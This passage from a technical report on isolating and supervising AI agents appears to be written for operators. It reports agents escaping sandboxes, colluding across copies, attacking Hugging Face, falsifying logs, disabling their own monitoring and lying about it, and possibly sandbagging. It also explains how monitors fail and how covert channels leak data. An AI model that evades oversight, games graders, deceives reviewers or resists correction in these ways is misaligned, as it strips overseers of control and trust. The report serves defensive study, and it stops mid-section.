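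Some safety properties are unenforceable too. The rule "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" is broken at a definite moment, but if the agent is stopped before then, the customer still keeps waiting. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps avoids this problem, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

A monitor also can't tell whether a program follows the rule "the output reveals nothing about the secret", but for a different reason. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 10, and an agent's program reads it and prints 7. The output reveals nothing if the program always prints 7, but it reveals everything if the program prints the secret, which happens to be 7. The two cases can look the same to the monitor because the difference is in what the program would have printed if the secret had been, say, 3, and the monitor never sees that run.

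Operators therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on network traffic after reading the file. This blocks the leak but also harmless messages. For example, an agent that reads a database password could never connect to the database. Credential substitution avoids this problem for passwords, because the agent can use the password without reading it. It doesn't help with customer records that the agent has to read to do its job.

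Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor meets Anderson's first two requirements and can stop the program. The operator also has to define "send" completely, and Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be buried deep in a system. An agent might put data into a request to look up a site's address, or save it in a shared folder for another agent to send. In OpenShell, the kernel restricts files and the proxy restricts connections, so to enforce the rule in the table, something would have to notify the proxy when a program reads the secret file.

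### Stopping measures, from mildest to most severe

When a check fails or a monitor raises an alarm, the operator can choose how much to interrupt:

| Measure | What it preserves | What it can't undo or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | The run, which continues | Attempts by another route |
| Withdraw credentials | The run and its local work | Changes already made with them |
| Cut the network | Running programs, memory and disk | Data already sent; damage inside the sandbox |
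| Freeze the virtual machine | Memory and disk as they were | Jobs already running elsewhere |
| Take a snapshot | A copy for investigators | Anything, unless combined with another measure |
| Terminate | Only what is stored elsewhere | Work left half done |
| Restore an earlier snapshot | The machine's earlier state | Effects outside the machine |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when an action is denied. This is useful if the agent was denied a sensitive file and can finish the task without it, but unwelcome if the person objected to the whole aim and the agent keeps pursuing it. An operator can count denials and move to a stronger measure after several.

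Credentials are easier to withdraw if the agent holds only placeholders and the supervisor keeps all the real keys. If a real key has leaked, the operator must cancel it at the service that issued it. The operator must also look for access the agent created while the key worked, such as a new account or a second key, because cancelling the first key may not remove it.

Cutting the network stops further uploads, though a script can still delete files in the sandbox. If the agent's harness is also in the sandbox, it loses contact with the model. NVIDIA's platform has an optional hardware component for this called Sentry (unrelated to the gVisor kernel of that name), which runs on a DPU network card. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the card sits between the agent and its model in one of NVIDIA's server designs, and Sentry can quarantine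 and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA also told Reuters the platform could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, but this is the vendor's judgement about a hypothetical case, not a test result.

Freezing the virtual machine is often the best first response to a serious alarm. The hypervisor stops giving the machine processor time, so nothing inside can do more damage or erase evidence. If the alarm proves false, the operator can resume the machine, although some of its connections may have timed out. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists suspending and resuming sandboxes as a feature added in October 2026. The operator also has to pause any harness outside the sandbox, or the harness may start a replacement sandbox.

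A snapshot copies the machine's memory and disk. Investigators need the memory because it can contain running programs and decrypted data that never reached the disk. It may also contain passwords and customers' data, so few people should have access to the copy. Investigators also need the model's conversation, which may be on another machine.

Termination ends the system's processes and frees the machine. Deleting an OpenShell sandbox also removes the credentials that OpenShell put there. But an operator who deletes the sandbox before taking a snapshot may be left with only the logs for an investigation.

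Restoring a machine from a snapshot also restores any malicious script the agent planted before the snapshot was taken. The restored agent won't remember what it did after the snapshot, so it may repeat an action, such as paying an invoice it has already paid. Before restarting the agent, someone should check the supervisor's log to find out what it has already done.

Guillotine, one of two designs discussed later, builds a comparable sequence into its isolation levels and adds voting rules for moving between them.

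### Work that has already left the machine

These measures act only on systems the operator controls. If the agent has rented a server elsewhere, scheduled a batch of emails or passed a task to another company's agent, that work can continue after the operator destroys the sandbox. The operator has to find each job in the logs and ask the service involved to cancel it.

Publication is especially hard to reverse. In the case described earlier, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox to publish results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the model's submission, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced during a test by another company. The published method was harmless, but a leaked password would have spread in the same way.

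Operators can plan how to undo some actions before the system takes them. With Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor package, a developer can register an "undo" call for each step of a task. If a later step fails, the package makes these calls in reverse order, for example removing an application and then the server it ran on. This method can remove a server or delete a draft email, but it can't undo an email that somebody has read.

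The package's kill switch can also hand an agent's unfinished steps to substitute agents. This helps if only the agent was faulty, but if the task itself was the problem, the substitutes may continue it.

### Human and machine speed

An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 180 actions during a 30-minute review, and a company with 50 such agents would have 9,000 actions to account for. OpenAI's target for issuing an alert is also 30 minutes, which doesn't include the time needed to decide how to respond.

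Making every action wait for a person's review would prevent this, but an hour's work consists of 360 actions, and at 30 minutes each the reviews would take 180 hours. Holding only actions that are hard to reverse is more practical. If one action in 100 is hard to reverse, every 100 actions take 1,000 seconds of work and 1,800 seconds of waiting, so the task takes 2.8 times as long.

Alternatively, an automated monitor can freeze the agent at once and leave the decision to a person. This prevents the 180 actions, but each false alarm also stops the agent's work until the person responds. If the monitor wrongly freezes the agent once every 1,000 actions, the agent waits 30 minutes after about every 2.8 hours of work, and so spends 15% of its time frozen. An operator may accept this for an agent with access to customers' money, but find it excessive for one that tidies up documentation.

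### Approval fatigue

Quick approvals reduce the delay, but people who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked before running commands or changing files, and users could avoid the prompts by turning them off or working in a sandbox. Anthropic considers a sandbox safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability.

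In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many customers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while the automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

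Anthropic ran this test on its own product. A high block rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier stops harmless commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous actions still got past the classifier.

Research on code review provides similar evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe, but fatigue would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

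Prompts can be hard to judge even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code is in that script, even though the request looks routine.

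More prompts can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one checker prompts its user about every action, and the tired user catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another prompts rarely and lets half of the dangerous actions through without asking, but its more alert user catches 17% of the other half, or 8.5% of the total. Both arrangements miss more than 90% of dangerous actions, so the lists of permitted actions and the automated checks have to stop most of them.

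*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and prohibiting some altogether. It also recommends checkpoints from which people can undo an agent's changes, so they don't have to catch every mistake in advance. These proposals are meant for further study and have not been tested. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with about 3% of individual permission requests, which is an encouraging sign that people read more carefully when there is more to decide.

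The choice of reviewer may also matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. It also advises against choosing a reviewer who benefits when the work is approved. A developer with a deadline has this conflict of interest whenever a coding agent asks for permission to continue.

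## What changes when the system pursues its own objectives

A cloud provider must assume that any customer might attack its hypervisor, though very few do. Most customers just want their programs to run and don't care about the layer beneath them, so attackers tend to stand out. The provider can cut off an attacker without losing its other customers.

A misaligned model pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. "Pursues" here means only that the model's actions keep steering towards some outcome, which doesn't require anything like human desire. A monitor that might stop the model is an obstacle, and getting around it is useful for almost any goal. The misaligned model is also the one doing the operator's work. Every copy has the same weights, so if one misbehaves, the operator has reason to doubt the rest.

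In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI advised other organisations to assume that models may find unknown vulnerabilities and attack the control environment itself. It recommended several independent controls for each security objective, so that no single failure leaves the system open to attack.

### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of detection

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environments and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass. OpenAI was testing the models rather than deploying them, and had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards. It had received several warnings by then:

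| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first unauthorised message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | One internal team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an evaluation whose agents are using an internal service as a message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
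| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

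The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. Staff had noticed much of the behaviour but hadn't put the evidence together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or appreciate what the agents' communication meant, although another team had noticed it in May and on-call staff had come across it in June.

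On July 5, staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. That would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary intruder. But OpenAI then gave the same models the same kind of tasks, so they had the same reasons to look for another route. By July 8 the agents were communicating again.

The June 27 alert may have been easy to dismiss because signs of hacking are expected in a hacking evaluation. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have distinguished an attack on the assigned target from one on OpenAI's own systems. But these evaluations were among the tool-using runs that OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover.

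OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after using its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors caught such behaviour in past runs. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on June 27. The new rule addresses this more directly than better detection does, because it requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show the alarm is false.

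Even the decisive alert, which OpenAI's timeline puts at 12:03 UTC on July 19, did not stop the agents at once. Over the next five hours, agents reached part of the management layer by gaining control of one of the machines that ran their containers and administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the main model's family, but it found one more version running on July 29.

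### Behaving differently under observation

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment results in the system card it released with GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose that a model breaks its limits in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 test runs, the operator would expect to find

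10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 violation.

The operator would then estimate a rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. To correct it, the operator would have to either make the tests harder to recognise or measure the rate in ordinary use.

A model might also deliberately perform badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Sandbagging could undermine tests of how easily people can monitor a model, because the results would depend on the model's cooperation. One OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety work, though this is not an established finding.

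The July incident offers more direct evidence. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that at least 20% of the roughly 1,300 agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified results. The falsifications they found involved small experiments and were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

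The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was never about people. The agents also did little to disguise their chain of thought, and many described the plan there in plain words. A monitor that reads reasoning would have worked well here, but a model that expected someone to read its reasoning might have written less.

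OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The transcripts it gave the investigators contain falsified results, which seems to contradict that report unless the two refer to different records. This uncertainty is another reason to keep logs outside the agent's machine.

### Permitted actions and cooperating copies

OpenAI had given the agents access to an internal service so that they could install software packages. The agents used this service as their first message board, leaving notes for each other without needing to break in. A reference monitor would have allowed each request, because it checks whether an action is permitted, not the purpose of the action. The operator could have made the service read-only for agents, but it would first have had to recognize that agents could use it to communicate.

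Cloud customers rarely have a reason to help each other attack their host, but copies of a model have the same dispositions and often similar tasks, so what one copy discovers tends to be useful to the others. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often shared information with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result.

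Cooperation also makes each agent's restraint less valuable. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 99.9% chance of declining to cross a boundary. The chance that at least one crosses it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

and that agent can then tell the others how. Several agents in July did refuse. One described the activity on the board as clearly unethical and left. But another agent that had stopped over the same concern carried on after a peer posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

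A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory can still miss a plan divided among several agents. One agent may ask a question, a second may answer it, and a third may use the answer days later. The operator has to compare trajectories across agents and watch the places where agents can leave information for each other.

The monitor may be a copy of the model it watches. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that this was intentional, but acknowledged that they might have missed deliberate deception. An operator can reduce this risk by using monitors from different model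 families and having people check a sample of their work.

### Agents that maintain the monitoring system

By definition, the workload has no permitted way to change the management layer. That separation becomes hard to maintain when agents write the software that starts workloads, attaches monitors and collects logs. An agent may then be able to change the code that supervises it without breaking into anything, because its job already includes editing that code.

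OpenAI disclosed on October 20, 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one had then denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI published its account on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of an agent launching a new deployment with monitoring switched off. Monitoring still covered the agent but not the workload it launched. A monitor could, for example, read the command that started the new service but not what a model in that service wrote afterwards.

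A workload that an agent starts should therefore inherit the agent's monitoring, just as it should draw on the agent's budget.

OpenAI says it has instructed Auto-Review, a model that checks its coding agents' actions, to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement.

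The second change is probably the more important. OpenAI already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures, so its success depends on a model recognising such attempts more reliably than before. Automatic termination changes what happens if the reviewer makes a mistake. If an agent forgot or removed the monitor, the service would not run, instead of running unobserved. This works only if agents can't edit the program that enforces the rule, or at least can't do so without a person's approval.

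Neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and no automatic control stopped either agent. A lower rating may fit the direct harm, since both agents were doing ordinary engineering. But disabling a monitor can hide later, more serious behaviour, so its severity is hard to judge at the time.

### Influence on staff

In the management layer, a hypervisor can ignore everything an agent writes, but staff have to read the agent's reports, answer its questions and decide whether to approve its changes. They may also learn what the agent did mainly from its own account.

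In the October case, the programmer asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor and received a false answer. The programmer could have found the truth in the code changes or in the new service's settings. An operator should treat an agent's assurance about its own supervision as a reason to check such records.

Wijk and colleagues found that in July an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading, innocuous description. Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. One refused on the grounds that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security.

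There is still little evidence of agents systematically manipulating their operator's staff. OpenAI found few signs that the models in the July incident had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The larger weakness that month was organisational, because staff did not act on the genuine warnings they had.

### The dispute over cause

Researchers disagree about why agents behave in these ways. An agent might follow instructions too literally, without considering what their author would want. It might seek reward by doing whatever it expects a grader to score highly. Or it might have developed an objective of its own, such as acquiring access or avoiding oversight, that it would pursue even if nobody was grading it.

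#### The July attack

OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified vulnerability in their assigned target. Investigators later examined between 10 and 30 transcripts for each of several questions about intent, and found that agents often wrote that the behaviour was not what OpenAI had intended. This evidence makes it hard to accept what Fortune (2026) reported soon after the attack, that the agents had only been completing a task and might not have regarded their work as cheating.

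OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

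Their tally covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system labelled each agent's motives, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
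| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60 as interested in the scorer and about 30 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and many agents' motives were ambiguous, so the difference between 97 and 89 is not informative. Still, interest in the scorer was clearly widespread.

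Reward seeking explains much of this cheating and probing. OpenAI found that such behavior had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

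But the agents misunderstood how to earn the reward they were seeking. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer would accept, and they could have passed by submitting it, because the scorer did not check how they had found it. This kind of reward seeking depends on what a model expects of its grader, so an operator can't predict the behaviour from the real grading program alone.

Reward seeking is also a weaker explanation for why agents sacrificed their own chances to help others. OpenAI suspects that the models generalised from training in which cooperation was useful. Agents may also have treated their peers' requests as instructions, which would be obedience, though not to the operator. Some agents later gathered access and credentials that the group might use in future. This resembles an independent objective, but most of it was still aimed at passing the evaluation.

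#### The October incidents

Over-literal obedience is a more plausible explanation in the October case. OpenAI said that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company is still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI wrote, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." An agent's false denial fits the second explanation slightly better, but models also make false statements about their work by mistake.

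OpenAI plans to use paired evaluations, which compare an agent's behaviour in two nearly identical situations. Suppose an agent transfers 1,000 programs that contain a safety monitor, and 1,000 that contain an equally inconvenient usage counter with no role in oversight. If it drops the monitor from 20 programs and the counter from 21, it is probably just careless with anything that gets in the way. If it drops the monitor from 20 and the counter from two, the monitor's role in oversight seems to affect the agent's behaviour.

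OpenAI will also restart agents from the same point many times to find out how often they make the same choice, and will examine their internal activations. A comparison could be spoiled if the agent realises what OpenAI is testing.

#### Safeguards that depend on the answer

METR has argued that investigators should ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes of an incident, according to The Decoder. Several common safeguards would work against one cause and fail against another:

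| Safeguard | Over-literal obedience | Reward seeking | Independent objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Likely to help | Helps if the model expects violations to cost it reward | Little help |
| Better graders and solvable tasks | Some help | Likely to help | Uncertain; the model may learn to hide the behaviour |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning | Effective if the reasoning is complete | Effective unless the model expects its reasoning to affect the reward | Least reliable, since the model may leave its plans unwritten |
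| Isolation, withheld credentials and outside logs | Effective while they hold | Effective while they hold | Effective while they hold, but likely to face more determined attacks |

OpenAI has some evidence for the first row. After the July incident, it tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. This suggests that much of the behaviour responds to guidance. The remaining cases may have a different cause, and they may matter most.

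OpenAI is also training models to recognise impossible tasks and stop, to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions during long runs. These measures make sense if the July agents mainly sought reward or accepted their peers' goals. Until the cause is clearer, an operator has good reason to rely first on the controls in the last row, because they can be designed without knowing the model's motives.

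### Lampson's confinement problem

Even a well-isolated program may be able to send out information. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data to the program's owner.

The program might write the data to a file or send a message, and an operating system can block both. It might also hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Lampson's third possibility was a covert channel, which uses something not meant to carry information. For example, a program could affect how busy the computer is while another program measures the delays.

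The simplest solution is to stop the confined program from calling any other program, but this makes most programs useless. Lampson therefore allowed such calls only if the other program is either trustworthy or confined in the same way. OpenAI's package service met neither condition in July, because isolated agents could reach it and it could reach the internet.

The speed of a covert channel determines what it can carry. Suppose a program signals one bit each second by being busy for a 1 and idle for a 0. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the channel carries

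2,592,000 ÷ 8 = 324,000 bytes,

or 324 kilobytes. A 40-character access key needs 320 bits and takes less than five and a half minutes. Model weights that total 1 terabyte would take about 250,000 years. If 1,200 agents each had a separate channel, they could send only about 389 megabytes in the 30 days, or 0.04% of the weights.

An operator can slow the channel by adding random activity that makes the signal harder to read. If the noise reverses each bit with probability p, information theory gives the most that each signal can reliably carry, in bits, as

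C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With no noise, C is 1. If the noise reverses 40% of the bits, C falls to about 0.029, and the channel carries about 9.4 kilobytes in 30 days. A key still gets through, but takes about three hours. If the operator replaced its keys every hour, each one would be useless before it arrived in full. Adding noise uses computing time. Neither noise nor key replacement helps much if the secret is a short fact that stays useful, such as a customer's diagnosis.

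A covert channel can also carry instructions between agents. A signal to begin an agreed plan needs only one bit, so a channel far too slow to leak weights could still coordinate copies that the operator meant to keep apart.

Lampson thought blocking covert channels completely might require a lot of resources, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the channels' capacity instead. For AI agents, this means keeping small secrets away from the workload and limiting channel capacity mainly to protect large secrets. Hardware designers can remove some channels by giving the workload its own processor and memory.

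### Whether anyone can verify containment

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argued that no program can reliably determine whether an arbitrary AI system would cause harm. Their proof adapts Alan Turing's result from 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish. In outline:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
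2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in a setting where T itself can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Turing proved that nothing can answer this in every case, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

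The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it finished or repeated an earlier state. This is impractical, because even 1 kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

A better reply is that an operator doesn't need a perfect checker. The proof concerns one that must give the right answer about every program, whereas an operator may refuse whatever it cannot verify. If H is the set of harmless programs and A is the set that the operator accepts, containment requires only

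A ⊆ H.

Alfonseca and colleagues' result implies that no checker can accept exactly the set of harmless programs. An operator can still choose a checker that accepts fewer programs, rejecting some harmless ones along with the dangerous ones.

Linux checks eBPF programs before running them in the kernel. It rejects some safe programs because it can't verify that they are safe, and developers have to rewrite them in a form it can check.

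An operator could achieve perfect containment by refusing everything, so the difficulty is making A large enough to be useful. Rules about memory or running time are precise enough to check, but nobody has an equally precise definition of harm to people, and no known method can prove that a large language model will never cause it. In practice, an operator can check narrower things, such as whether a workload has a working monitor or a network connection has an approved destination, and refuse anything that fails these checks.

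The same policy can apply to events that staff don't understand. On June 27, it would have required OpenAI to stop its evaluation until someone could explain why the agents were probing the company's internal network. OpenAI would have lost some test results, but its staff would have had two weeks before the attack to investigate the message board they had just found.

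## Two designs that assume the AI is hostile: Guillotine and Airlock

Guillotine and Airlock assume that the AI itself may try to break out, whereas most isolation technology protects a machine from outside intruders, untrusted customers or faulty programs. Guillotine confines the model on the inference server, while Airlock confines the agent's program and the code it runs.

### Guillotine's separate processors

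In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor for models powerful enough to threaten humanity. They worry mainly about a model that studies its own sandbox to find a way out, or that keeps improving itself. The design would need new chips, and the workshop paper reports no implementation or measurements.

On an ordinary processor, a guest can learn about its hypervisor without reading the hypervisor's memory. The two take turns on the same core and share its caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. The guest can fill a cache, let the hypervisor run and then time how long it takes to read its own data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the hypervisor used.

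Guillotine avoids this by running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores, each group with its own caches and memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores have private connections to the model's cores, through which they can pause a core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power. While a core is paused, the hypervisor can also read and write the model's main memory.

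A model core has no instructions that affect the hypervisor or control a device directly. Popek and Goldberg's set S of sensitive instructions is therefore effectively empty, and the hypervisor has nothing to trap and emulate. This should simplify the hypervisor's code, which Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove correct mathematically.

The model reaches everything outside its own cores and memory through monitored channels called ports. To look up a document in a database, for example:

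1. The model's software writes a request into a region of memory that both groups of cores can use, and interrupts a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and decides whether to allow it.
3. If so, it operates the network card itself, puts the reply in the shared region and interrupts the model's core.

GPUs are also behind ports. The hardware limits how often the model can interrupt the hypervisor, so the model can't overwhelm it with requests.

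The hypervisor also fixes which parts of the model's memory may contain executable code. The model can't add to or change that code, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself while it runs. But if the approved software included a Python interpreter, the model could still run new scripts, because the processor treats a script as data. The model's weights are also data. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the memory that holds them, but explain the mechanism only for code.

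### Isolation levels, votes and heartbeats

Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model can use its ports, under the usual monitoring |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
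| 5. Decapitation | As level 4, but the system damages the cables, so staff must replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

A misbehaviour detector analyses what the hypervisor observes and sends alarms to a control console, a separate machine with seven administrators. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote but can never relax it. The administrators need three votes to move to a stricter level and five to move to a looser one.

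A model that tried to deceive the administrators would need to win over five of them to gain more freedom. It would also need five to prevent the others from tightening the isolation, since two honest administrators are one vote short. If the model had a 10% chance of deceiving each administrator independently, its chance of deceiving at least five would be

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.018%.

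It would have a 2.6% chance of deceiving at least three, enough to trigger a needless shutdown. This calculation optimistically assumes that each person is deceived independently, when one convincing false report might deceive everyone.

The paper makes no exception for level 6, so the three votes needed to restrict a port would apparently also be enough to destroy a data centre. Requiring more votes for destruction would reduce safety only slightly, since level 4 already stops the model. Level 5 mainly adds protection against a person whom the model has persuaded to reconnect the cables.

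Seven administrators also aren't enough to keep three on duty around the clock. That takes 504 hours a week, and seven people working 40 hours each provide only 280. The system would often have to rely on the hypervisor's automatic response until enough administrators could be reached by phone.

The console and the hypervisor's cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system goes offline. This prevents a model from escaping control by cutting the console's connection, but an ordinary fault would also shut the system down. If the two sides exchanged one heartbeat a second and lost one in a million, the system would shut down by mistake about every 12 days. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would prevent nearly all of these shutdowns if the losses were independent, and would delay a necessary shutdown by only two seconds. Going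 offline also erases the model's main memory, so investigators would lose evidence that level 3 preserves.

#### The proposed legal mandate

Mickens and colleagues argue that the law should require models that pose systemic risk, a category in the EU AI Act, to run on Guillotine-style systems. Regulators would set standards for building these systems, inspect source code, and use attestation to check running systems. They would also visit data centres to test the kill switches and look for hardware that a deceived technician might have added. Companies that followed the rules would face less legal liability if their models still caused harm.

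Each hypervisor would carry a certificate warning other computers that they are communicating with a potentially dangerous model. It would also refuse connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to prevent models from helping each other improve. This blocks only direct connections, so two models under Guillotine could still leave messages on a website that both had permission to use. OpenAI's agents communicated indirectly in July, through an internal package service.

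### Airlock's two confidential virtual machines

*Airlock*, a November 2026 paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes a working prototype. The prototype runs the agent, its tools and any agents it starts in one confidential virtual machine, and the supervisor, adapted from OpenShell's, in another.

Airlock assumes that the agent may take over its own kernel, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile and may help the agent. This precaution is reasonable, since in July OpenAI's agents gained control of one of the machines that ran their containers. With an ordinary hypervisor, an agent that took over the host could also take over the supervisor.

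Airlock relies on Arm CCA's Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the small firmware program that keeps confidential virtual machines apart. Airlock extends the RMM, building on MICA, a system from *Sharing is caring* (2026). At startup, each machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial software. If the policies agree, the RMM creates a region of memory that only these two machines can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing any memory with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards.

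#### A file request

Suppose the agent tries to read the `.env` file of passwords:

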